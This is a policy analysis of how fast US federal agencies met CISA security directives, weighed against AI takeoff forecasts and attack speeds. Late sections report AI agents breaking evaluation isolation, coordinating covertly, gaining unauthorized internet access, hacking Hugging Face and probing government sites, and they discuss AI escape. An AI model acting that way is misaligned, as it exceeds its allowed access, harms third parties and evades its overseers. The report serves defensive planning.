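BOD 15-01 and BOD 18-02 both gave agencies 30 days to fix problems. Agencies met that deadline for 69 percent of critical flaws on public systems under BOD 15-01, but for only 18 percent of serious weaknesses in high value assets under BOD 18-02. Many of those weaknesses required a new network design or better-trained staff, which an agency can rarely manage in a month.

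GAO reports that DHS eventually stopped counting structural weaknesses toward its main performance measure. The department's new July 2020 target was for agencies to fix 75 percent of serious configuration errors in high value assets within 30 days.

Changing a setting can also be slow. To adopt a DMARC policy of "reject", an agency edits one short public record, but it first has to find every service that sends mail on its behalf.

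### The length of the deadline

Longer deadlines did not guarantee higher on-time rates. Agencies had a year to set up DMARC and finished 57 to 74 percent of their domains on time. In 2020, when they had 15 or 30 days to fix each flaw, their on-time rate was 75 percent, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Deadlines seem to affect when agencies act. Adoption of both HSTS and DMARC rose sharply in the last month before each was due, which a gradual trend would not explain. If agencies put work off until the deadline is close, a shorter deadline could get it done sooner, at least for jobs that do not need new equipment or a long search.

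A short deadline is also a sign that a flaw is dangerous, so its effect is hard to isolate. Edwards found that organizations worldwide generally fixed listed flaws faster when CISA had set a shorter deadline, although the deadlines bound almost none of them. These organizations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. Agencies may likewise hurry to meet a one-week deadline because they fear an attack, and might have hurried without the deadline.

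### Dependence on vendors

More than 50 agencies could not turn off 3DES until their email providers let them, so their own staff's skill or effort hardly mattered. Other evidence also suggests that suppliers often determine how quickly organizations make security changes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how many websites use a new form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Fewer than 7 percent of government domains in Canada, Germany and India used it by default. Adoption was high among sites hosted by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and varied little between countries, because a site on a platform that had switched got the new encryption regardless of its own government's policy.

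Relying on an outside provider can speed up patching as well as slow it down. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024) summarizes research on the server software of medium and large US organizations. Of the six traits shown, cloud hosting had the largest effect. It lowered by about 11 percentage points the chance that an organization was running software with a severe flaw that already had a fix. Being a government organization changed that chance by only about half a point. An agency whose provider patches automatically may meet a three-day deadline without doing anything, but an agency with a slow provider can do little except complain or disconnect.

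### Visibility to outside scans

Jeanette Manfra, who oversaw the early directives, said her team had tried "religiously" to keep its ability to measure compliance independently, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Faces Enforcement Issues With Cybersecurity Directives*. But GAO found that scans covered only two of the five directives it examined.

Results are better documented for the directives that CISA checked by scanning, but they do not prove that scanning made agencies faster, because the work also differed. CISA can scan only internet-facing systems, and fixing those mostly meant installing patches and changing settings. The network devices covered by BOD 16-02 were often ones CISA could not scan, and many also needed replacing.

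The Interior Department's websites offer a closer comparison because they all had to meet the same rules. Those on the official dashboard complied about twice as often as those missing from it. Monitoring probably helped, but staff may have forgotten some of the unlisted sites, and a forgotten site would do badly with or without a dashboard.

### Money and skilled staff

Agencies told GAO that outdated systems and a lack of specialized expertise were among their main obstacles. Email security data fit this account. SecurityWeek, citing Agari, reported that after the 2018 deadline, 46 agencies had fully implemented DMARC, while 57 had no record or still had a policy of "none". Most agencies that fell short had only one or two domains.

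A lack of staff who know how to configure DMARC at small agencies would explain this better than workload would, since an agency with one domain has the least to do. Knowing how many of the 46 agencies that succeeded were also small would help test this explanation, because most agencies may have only a few domains.

GAO's sample also suggests that agencies that spent more on cybersecurity were more likely to comply fully. All 12 agencies in the sample had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in a year. In May 2019, three of them met every requirement of BOD 18-01, compared with six of the 83 agencies overall. If all 12 were among the 83, a random sample of 12 would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including three or more of the six. But three agencies are very few, and big spenders differ from small agencies in other ways.

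For BOD 16-02, the effects of money, hardware and the lack of outside checks can't be separated because all three problems affected the same devices. The comparison between patches and structural repairs is more convincing because both had the same deadline.

### Would agencies have improved anyway?

Comparing agencies before and after a directive cannot show that the directive made them patch faster, because other things changed at the same time. According to GAO, DHS told Congress that agencies were patching faster partly because BOD 15-01 had set clear expectations and timelines. CISA later credited the KEV catalog with a similar improvement, which SecurityWeek reported under the headline *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*.

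Some of those changes were technical. CISA notes that the .gov registry began automatically preloading new federal domains in 2017, so browsers would connect to them only over HTTPS. The share of protected domains would have grown even if agencies had ignored BOD 18-01. CISA's daily notices and automatic flags for listed flaws made problems easier to notice. These tools might have helped nearly as much without a deadline, though one could count them as part of the directives' effect.

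Publicity is another possible explanation for faster patching, especially of listed flaws. Administrators hear about attacks whether or not CISA lists the flaw, and manufacturers may put more effort into a patch once customers are being hacked. Edwards's comparison of listed and unlisted flaws doesn't separate the effect of the directive from these effects or from differences in severity.

Some progress was already under way before the directives, most clearly in web encryption. According to 18F, 43 percent of the main federal domains already used HSTS under OMB's 2015 policy before DHS issued BOD 18-01. Internet Society's *Deep Dive* (2020) found that all of the 100 most visited federal sites enforced encryption, compared with 91 percent of sites overall, and largely credited the DHS directive. OMB's earlier policy probably deserves more of the credit, since nearly all of the most popular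 federal sites already used HTTPS in the month BOD 18-01 was issued.

A trend can also hide a directive's effect. Fixed Intel, summarizing Qualys data on 10,000 organizations, reports that the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56 to 63 percent over four years, even though organizations closed far more flaws in total. If agencies faced the same growth in workload and a directive kept them from slowing down, a before-and-after comparison would show no improvement.

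### Evidence from comparison groups

Defense and intelligence agencies are the most natural comparison for BOD 18-01. They are part of the same government and had heard the same warnings about forged email, but they were exempt from the order. They almost entirely failed to adopt its email rule, according to a study by Agari and the nonprofit Global Cyber Alliance, cited in Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018). The comparison is imperfect because the military runs its own networks under its own rules.

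MediaPost reports that DMARC adoption among the Fortune 500 and large US technology companies, which had no mandate, rose from 28 percent in 2017 to 50 percent by early 2019. By Fortra's count, federal adoption rose from about 18 to 85 percent in the year after the order. If agencies would otherwise have improved by the same 22 points as the companies, the order added 45 points of the 67-point increase, or about two-thirds.

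This estimate is rough. Different security firms produced the two sets of figures, and agencies started from a lower level, which left more room to improve. FCW's *Feds lead industry in DMARC adoption* (2019) reports that Valimail, which produced the corporate figures, also gave the directive most of the credit for the federal increase, though Valimail sells DMARC services. Since both comparisons agree, BOD 18-01 probably caused most of the rise in federal DMARC adoption.

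The evidence that the directives sped up patching is weaker. In Edwards's data, federal agencies met more of the KEV deadlines than other organizations did, but the data do not cover the years before the catalog, so agencies may already have been faster. BOD 19-02 also set deadlines for the same public systems, which could explain some of the lead. CISA's own figures compare two periods for both groups and show a larger improvement at agencies, but they lack the starting levels needed to judge how much of it the KEV directive caused.

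Being public bodies does not seem to explain why federal agencies are faster. Government as a whole, including states and cities, was one of the slower sectors in Edwards's study, and the NBER summary shows almost no effect of government status. Singanamalla and colleagues found that most governments also trail commercial websites in using HTTPS. These results make it seem more likely that federal policy explains the federal lead, although federal agencies also have bigger budgets than most towns.

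Studies of other regulated sectors are little help in judging how much the directives caused. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found faster repairs in healthcare and telecommunications and presumed that regulation was the reason. In the NBER data, the estimates for healthcare and finance have opposite signs, although the US government regulates both heavily. Mellafe calls a binding mandate the strongest known predictor of rapid DMARC adoption, but bases this claim largely on BOD 18-01 itself. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, noted that little data existed on how the US government's patching mandates had affected organizations.

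### What a better study would need

A convincing study of the directives' effect would track the same flaws at federal agencies and at similar organizations outside the directives, starting well before an order and continuing after it. It would use the same scanner for both groups and include flaws that were still open at the end. CISA probably has much of this data already, since it scans federal agencies as well as state governments and companies that sign up.

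BOD 19-02 also created a cutoff that researchers could use to test whether its deadlines sped up repairs. Agencies had 15 days to fix a flaw scored 9.0 under version 3 of CVSS but 30 days to fix one scored 8.9, although the two are almost equally severe. If repair times dropped sharply at 9.0 among federal agencies but not among other organizations, the deadline would be the likely cause.

The gap between the end of BOD 19-02 in June 2026 and the full new timelines in December offers another test of whether the deadlines kept agencies fast. If they did, agencies should have repaired unlisted critical flaws on public servers more slowly during the gap, compared with repairs of the same flaws elsewhere. Some agencies may have started following the new timelines early, which would make any slowdown smaller.

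### Enforcement without fines

DHS needed other agencies to accept its new power before it could use that power effectively. Gabriel Taran, a DHS lawyer, recalled that other agencies "didn't trust DHS necessarily to do this" or doubted that one agency should direct the rest, ExecutiveGov reported. Independent measurement helped, because a scan result is harder to dispute than an opinion about an agency's security.

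CISA relies mainly on embarrassment and attention from above, through its scorecards, escalation and reports to OMB and Congress. DHS credited escalation with faster fixes but did not compare escalated cases with similar ones it had not escalated.

This pressure has limits. One agency in GAO's sample failed to fix a serious weakness within 30 days and then did not send the required monthly reports. If an agency ignores both the deadline and the reporting requirement, CISA can only contact someone more senior.

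OMB's power over budgets could be a stronger threat, but in the one case GAO describes, OMB offered help instead. DHS had also suggested in March 2019 that OMB examine agencies' budgets to check that they were using all available resources, including for training and hiring specialists. Such a review would put some pressure on agencies that blame a lack of funds while spending on other things.

None of the directives carried fines, so the cases cannot show whether fines would have made agencies comply faster. A fine would also take public money that the agency might need for repairs.

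Better monitoring may do more. After GAO's 2020 audit, DHS planned to check compliance through CDM and CyberStat, a program of review meetings with agencies, according to FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020). *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that an agency that must fix every flaw it finds has a reason to look less carefully, and that automatic reporting under BOD 26-04 removes this temptation. The dashboard receives data whatever the agency decides about repairs, so CISA can notice if the agency scans less. This works only where the monitoring tools are in place and the data are accurate, and GAO found serious gaps in both in 2025.

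### CISA's staff cuts and the shutdowns

Scorecards and escalation depend on CISA having enough people. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, left through buyouts or deferred resignations after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, according to Stanford CIS (2025), a research center on internet law. By the end of May, almost all senior leaders had resigned or announced that they would.

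When the government shut down on October 1, 2025, CISA kept 889 of its roughly 2,500 remaining employees at work without pay, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown*. DHS then laid off about 176 people. If all of them worked at CISA, they made up 7 percent of its staff as of May, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that the layoffs affected the divisions for stakeholder engagement and infrastructure security, and possibly the one for integrated operations. It did not name the Cybersecurity Division, which leads the work on directives.

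CISA planned to keep about a third of its staff at work during the DHS shutdown of February 2026. Gottumukkala, then its acting director, warned that a shutdown would weaken incident response and security assessments, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026).

The administration defends the layoffs by saying CISA had strayed from its purpose. Tricia McLaughlin, a DHS assistant secretary, said the agency had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering" under President Biden and that the layoffs would help get it "back on mission", Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) reported. The White House similarly argues that a further cut of about $700 million and 900 jobs would remove redundant programs and refocus CISA on defending federal networks and working with operators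 of critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*. If so, the cuts should largely spare the directives, which are central to defending federal networks.

CISA's visible output has not fallen. It issued two major directives in the first half of 2026 and has been adding flaws to the KEV catalog slightly faster than in 2023 and 2024. Automated scans need fewer people than most of its other work. But CISA does not appear to have published how many systems it scanned during the shutdowns, how quickly it followed up on late fixes, or whether agencies patched more slowly, as they did around the 2018 to 2019 shutdown.

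Work that people must do by hand is more vulnerable to staff shortages. After GAO criticized the backlog of high value asset assessments, DHS hired more staff and combined its two assessments into one so that it could examine each top-tier system every three years. With fewer assessors, the backlog could return. The shutdown may also have delayed checks on the 2025 Cisco order, though they might have taken as long with a full staff. Agencies' inventories were due on October 2, the second day of the shutdown, and CISA announced 41 days later that some devices marked as patched were still vulnerable.

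In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress said little was known about the effects of CISA's staffing cuts and asked GAO to study them, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had said earlier in the year that he planned to hire 300 people, less than a third of the number who had left. In October, CISA set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. The first months of the full three-day rule will fall during that review.

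## How directive speed compares with attack speed and AI takeoff

Judging by past directives, agencies could patch most of their public systems during a six-month AI takeoff, but they could secure only about half of their firewalls and routers and could not finish redesigning their networks. A three-year takeoff would leave time to secure the remaining firewalls and routers. These estimates assume that the directive is already in force when the takeoff starts. They also leave out flaws that only the attackers know about, which no patching deadline covers.

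### Estimates of how long a takeoff would last

In an AI takeoff, AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, and its abilities grow much faster than before. Estimates of how long this would last range from minutes to centuries, partly because forecasters define its start and end differently.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three cases for how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of one of the book's chapters, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. Progress speeds up if AI adds effort faster than the difficulty grows.

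In a 2023 model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If only human investment drove progress, effective compute would roughly triple each year, and the takeoff would last about eight years. In his full model, where AI does a growing share of the research, the takeoff lasts about five years with his best-guess inputs and a median of about three years when he varies them.

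After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson gave a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 20 percent chance of one shorter than about ten months. His median stayed at three years, which may now be too long. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and in his model, takeoff tends to be faster when AI is easier to build.

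New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore argued in 2025 that AI could set off a runaway loop on existing hardware just by improving AI software.

The *AI 2027* scenario relies on this loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) estimates how long people alone would need for each step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and how much AI would speed up the work. They guessed that people would typically need four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers. With AI speeding up research 5-fold at the start and 25-fold at the end, this step would take about four months. Their median forecast for the whole takeoff was about a year, with an 80 percent interval from three months to more than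 70 years.

Their group has since moved toward forecasting slower takeoffs. Its December 2025 model focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, better taste alone does not create a runaway loop, because each doubling of the research speedup takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of going from a fully automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance in under three years.

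In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview published in August, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. The group's latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came after that interview and lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs by counting the time it takes to train models with improved algorithms. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation could make the takeoff longer.

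*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen once AI does all AI research. It uses a number, r, to compare the growth of the AI workforce with diminishing returns. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of r based on past progress in three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

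### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Other bottlenecks may well appear. Chan and colleagues mention limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so a six-month takeoff would have room for only two in a row, though companies might find ways to keep improving a model after its main training. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists further critics, including Thorstad, Potapov and Seewald, who question whether there is enough support for assuming that growth will accelerate rapidly, or for claims about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice.

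The most concrete case for a slower course comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their basic model, AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips only if

a + b × c > 1

Here, a is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, b is how much AI's abilities rise when algorithms improve, and c is how much the search speeds up when those abilities rise. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in the input. With made-up values of a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the total is 0.82, and growth slows. If c doubled to 0.8, the total would be 1.14, and growth would speed up.

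The economists calculated that, to meet this condition, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the gain has been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

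Their result is compatible with that of Chan and colleagues, who also think AI has not yet reached the threshold and whose tenfold speedup begins only after full automation. AI companies are moving toward full automation. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

| Forecast | Start and end of the takeoff | Length |
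|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days, months or years, or decades or centuries |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can automate 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Median 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Lifland, 2026 | Automated coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Full automation of AI research to tenfold pace | About 1.5 years if r stays at 1.2 to 1.9 |

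Network defenders may run out of time before any of these endpoints. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity long before it does so in general. They think this would give society more time to respond, but federal agencies would have less time to do so.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Attackers already exploit many flaws before the deadline to patch them. CISA reported in 2021 that 42 percent of the flaws that attackers are known to have used were in use on the day of disclosure, 50 percent within two days and 75 percent within 28 days.

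By these figures, no patching deadline could get agencies ahead of every first attack. An agency that patched every flaw 28 days after disclosure would be protected before the first attack for 25 percent of exploited flaws. Patching after two days would raise that share to 50 percent, and patching on the day of disclosure would raise it to at most 58 percent. Faster patching still helps with the other flaws, because most organizations are not among the first victims.

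Attacks seem to have become faster since then. Google measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates the latest mean at minus seven days, which means that the first attack came a week before the patch on average.

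The mean can be negative even if attackers usually strike after the patch. Suppose they first use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is (90 − 160) ÷ 10 = −7 days, but an agency that installed each patch within a week would fix nine of the ten flaws before attackers used them. However, Kutscher describes attacks before the patch as routine, and CISA's 42 percent figure also suggests that they are.

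Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, a security company, counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. It also reports that the median time until CISA lists a flaw fell from 8.5 to 5 days, whereas Barracuda found that listing had become slower. Rapid7 does not specify when it starts counting those days, so it is hard to tell which trend is right.

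AI was not the main cause of these changes through 2025. Kutscher reports that some malware queried language models during attacks, but that most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and weaknesses in organizations.

AI could make a bigger difference to attacks that start from a published patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the changed code, and with it the flaw. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes skill and many attempts, but a computer can check whether each attempt works. Chan and colleagues say that recent AI progress in coding has relied on this kind of fast, verifiable feedback. In the PHP case of October 2026, attackers succeeded against decoy servers three days after the patches came out, though AI's contribution is unclear.

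AI agents can also break into systems without waiting for a person to plan each step. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI, which were supposed to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorized internet access and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to obtain private information.

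Even very fast patching would leave attackers other ways in. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Other intrusions began with methods such as phone calls that tricked employees, or with access from an earlier break-in. When one criminal group handed its access to another, the median delay was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, which is too fast for any patching deadline to interrupt.

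### Drafting, deadline and long tail

A directive takes longer than the time agencies are given to comply. Officials first have to write the order, and some systems stay unfixed long after the deadline.

CISA's process sets no time limit for drafting directives, and only a few cases give any indication of how long it takes. Reuters reported in May 2026 that officials were considering a three-day patching deadline. CISA issued the rule on June 10, so officials had been working on it for at least ten days and probably much longer. Emergency directives can come out much faster, sometimes on the day a threat becomes public.

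A standing rule avoids this delay because CISA only has to add a flaw to the KEV catalog.

| Type of order | Time before the deadline starts | Deadline | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New listing under a standing rule | Typically 1 to 2 weeks from publication to listing | 3 or 14 days | About 1% of listed flaws on public systems still open in late 2024 |
| Emergency directive | Same day to 38 days after disclosure | Hours to 3 days | More than 13 months to remove the SolarWinds intruders |
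| New BOD | Probably weeks or months of drafting | Weeks to 2 years | Nearly 2 years past the deadline for firewalls and routers |

A standing rule is an advantage only if it is in place beforehand. BOD 26-04 gave agencies 180 days before they had to meet all its deadlines. If a six-month takeoff had begun on the day CISA issued the directive, the full rule would have taken effect only about three days before the takeoff ended.

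### Four tasks and three windows

The table shows roughly how much agencies could finish within a week, six months and three years of a flaw being detected or an order taking effect. These estimates are based on agencies working as fast as they did under earlier directives.

| Task | One week | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a critical flaw on public systems | About half done | Mostly done | Done where a patch exists |
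| Change a setting (DMARC to "reject") | Barely started | Less than half done | Mostly done |
| Secure or replace firewalls and routers | Barely started | About half done | Done, by agencies' own reports |
| Redesign weak networks | Not done | A few simpler cases done | Partly done |

The six-month estimate for patching follows from the averages under BOD 15-01. In the third year, agencies took a mean of 13 days to fix a critical flaw. At most 13 ÷ 180, or about 7 percent, of those flaws could have taken longer than 180 days, because a larger share would have raised the mean above 13. In the first year, when the mean was 53 days, at most 29 percent could have taken that long. The true shares could be higher than these limits if DHS left flaws that were still open out of its averages.

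Settings can change faster than the table suggests if one supplier controls them for many agencies.

Redesign is the only task that agencies would probably not finish in three years. By October 2019, they had fixed 62 percent of the serious weaknesses that DHS had found in high value assets, but these included simpler problems as well as badly designed networks. DHS also had to find the weaknesses first, and at its 2019 pace it would have needed almost six years to examine all the top-tier systems. CISA may examine them faster now that it has combined its two assessments.

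A one-week takeoff would be close to Bostrom's fast case, and Davidson gave only a 3 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than about five weeks. Six months falls between the 10th and 20th percentiles of his forecast, and three years is his median. Lifland thought in December 2025 that a takeoff would more likely than not be shorter than three years.

Agencies took two years to secure their firewalls and routers. Lifland's more recent median forecast for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is also two years. By that forecast, if CISA issued a similar order on the day an automated coder arrived, agencies would have about an even chance of finishing before superintelligence.

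CISA might not know that an AI takeoff had begun. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the companies' research without outsiders noticing. They argue that governments must prepare before this happens because progress would outpace normal policymaking.

There may be little time left to prepare. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group estimates that AI progress is at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, shortly before agencies must remove the last of the unsupported edge devices they have identified.

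The table also assumes that agencies' workload stays the same. Under BOD 15-01, about 40 critical flaws were open at a time, and repairs took about 16 days on average. If AI led to ten times as many flaws, agencies would have to cut the average repair time to 1.6 days to keep the number of open flaws at 40.

Chan and colleagues think attack and defense might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. This is plausible for patches, because defenders can use AI to write and install them. New firewalls and redesigned networks are more like vaccines, another of their examples. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

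### Flaws that only the attacker knows

A rule triggered by known attacks, like the KEV deadlines, cannot help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about. BOD 26-04 also sets deadlines for flaws not on the KEV list, without requiring evidence of an attack. However, someone other than the attacker still has to find and disclose the flaw.

The 2025 attacks on Cisco firewalls show that a shorter deadline might achieve little when attacks begin before the flaws are public. Cisco believed the attackers had been able to tamper with the devices since at least 2024, at least 268 days before the flaws became public. Agencies then had about 34 hours to install the patches. If the attackers had used the same flaws throughout, patching instantly would have shortened the total exposure by only about half a percent.

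An AI takeoff could make this problem much worse. Whoever had the most capable AI might find many unknown flaws and keep them secret, unless defenders found them first. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use a very rapid takeoff to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Agencies can limit the damage from flaws they don't know about by taking systems off the public internet and dividing up their networks so that an intruder cannot easily move around. But dividing up a network is a form of redesign, the slowest of the four tasks, so agencies would have to start well before a takeoff.

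Better records would help agencies find intruders who got in through an unknown flaw. Kutscher reports that attackers using Brickstorm, a backdoor for network devices, have stayed undetected for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy is to keep logs for only 90. Under that policy, an agency that discovered such an intruder would no longer have the logs from the day of the break-in. Keeping logs longer takes more storage, but agencies could do it much sooner than they could redesign their networks.

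## Whether directives could be made fast and broad enough

Directives could make federal agencies harder to attack during an AI takeoff, mainly if agencies do the slow work beforehand. They would do little for power companies, data centers or AI developers, because CISA cannot issue directives to them. AI could speed up repairs, and planned disconnection could allow more time for them, but neither would give CISA authority over those companies. Large changes can also take a long time even with compulsory deadlines, as with the government's move to new encryption, which agencies are to complete by 2035.

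### The case for directives

The government already has the authority it needs over its own civilian systems. DHS can act on a reasonable suspicion of a threat, and the president can order it to move faster. On June 2, 2026, President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave CISA 30 days to release directives that would speed up the defense of civilian systems. CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days later. Officials were already considering such a rule, which may explain some of that speed, but CISA has also issued emergency directives on the same day a threat became public.

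Security work done before an AI takeoff also remains useful afterward. Once an agency has removed an unsupported firewall, no AI can attack through it, and patching an old flaw blocks AI attackers as well as human ones. AI could make neglected flaws more dangerous, because an attacker could try thousands of them with little effort against every system it finds.

Even imperfect defenses would help agencies. An AI agent that finds no easy way in may have to use methods that are slower or that defenders are more likely to notice. If the median takeoff forecasts of two to three years are right, agencies would also have time to replace old firewalls, though probably not to redesign their networks.

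A recent incident gives this argument modest support. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with federal websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic information or changed anything there.

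The AI evaluation lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. A month earlier, former officials had warned that autonomous agents might break into government systems unintentionally, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Ordinary defenses can evidently stop a crude attack by an AI agent, although nobody has shown that a directive stopped this one.

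### Systems that directives do not cover

A hostile AI would need computers to run on, and most of the suitable ones are in commercial data centers. CISA cannot order the owners of those data centers to patch anything, and it cannot give orders to private power companies, hospitals, banks, or the AI developers that hold the models. If an AI escaped from a developer's computers, or a thief copied it, well-patched federal agencies would be harder to attack, but their patching could not undo the escape or theft.

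When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, CISA had no authority over either company. Transluce also found rogue activity, some of it not clearly attributable to OpenAI, aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. CISA could have ordered the two departments, but not the five states, to fix a flaw.

The June order does not make CISA's directives binding outside the federal government. It directs CISA to give state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, easier access to security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, but they can decline the help. Organizations outside the government can follow CISA's deadlines voluntarily, but in Bitsight's data they met fewer deadlines than federal agencies did.

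The gap matters even if the only goal is to keep the government running, because a well-defended agency still needs electricity and telephone lines, and most companies that supply them have no duty to follow a directive.

### AI-assisted repair

AI can already shorten the early stages of a repair, which are finding a flaw, writing a fix and checking it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, or packages of code that other programs use. Claude had to patch bugs in some of them first. The proofs cover every input within their stated limits, not just the inputs that someone tests. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system.

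Those limits can be narrow. One of the proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error as long as they run a single sequence of instructions at a time and the input stays below a set size. The proof does not cover whether the programs do what their users need.

Many of the flaws that prompted CISA's urgent orders were in commercial products from companies such as Cisco, Microsoft and Ivanti, so the manufacturers would have to do much of the work of improving the code. Better code would not fix poorly segmented networks or stop employees from falling for phishing emails.

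The government has begun to organize AI-assisted repair. The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until July 2 to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the findings, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The order's voluntary review of new models could also give defenders a head start of up to 30 days.

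Under BOD 15-01, agencies fixed 58 to 87 percent of critical flaws within 30 days, depending on the year. They might fix a similar share during a 30-day head start if AI found every flaw, and manufacturers released every patch, on the first day. If those steps took two weeks, agencies would have 16 days left. In the slowest year, they fixed only half of the flaws in that time. The head start would not help against a model that its developer never submitted.

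Once a patch exists, testing and deployment already cause most of the delay, as the slow uptake of the Zerologon and PHP patches showed. Suppose a manufacturer needs 10 days to write a patch and an agency needs 16 to install it. If AI cut the writing time to one day, the total would fall from 26 days to 17, but it could not fall below 16 even if the patch were written instantly.

Faster discovery of vulnerabilities could make the bottleneck worse. If an agency can test and install 100 updates a week and AI raises the number it receives to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 1,300 after 26 weeks. Manufacturers can limit this by combining many fixes into one update, although this delays some fixes.

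AI could also take over much of the testing and installation. An agent might install a patch on a copy of a system, run the tasks staff normally do, then update a few real machines before the rest. Proofs could save time here if they showed that a patched program behaves exactly like the old one apart from the flaw, but a proof that a program has no memory errors does not show this.

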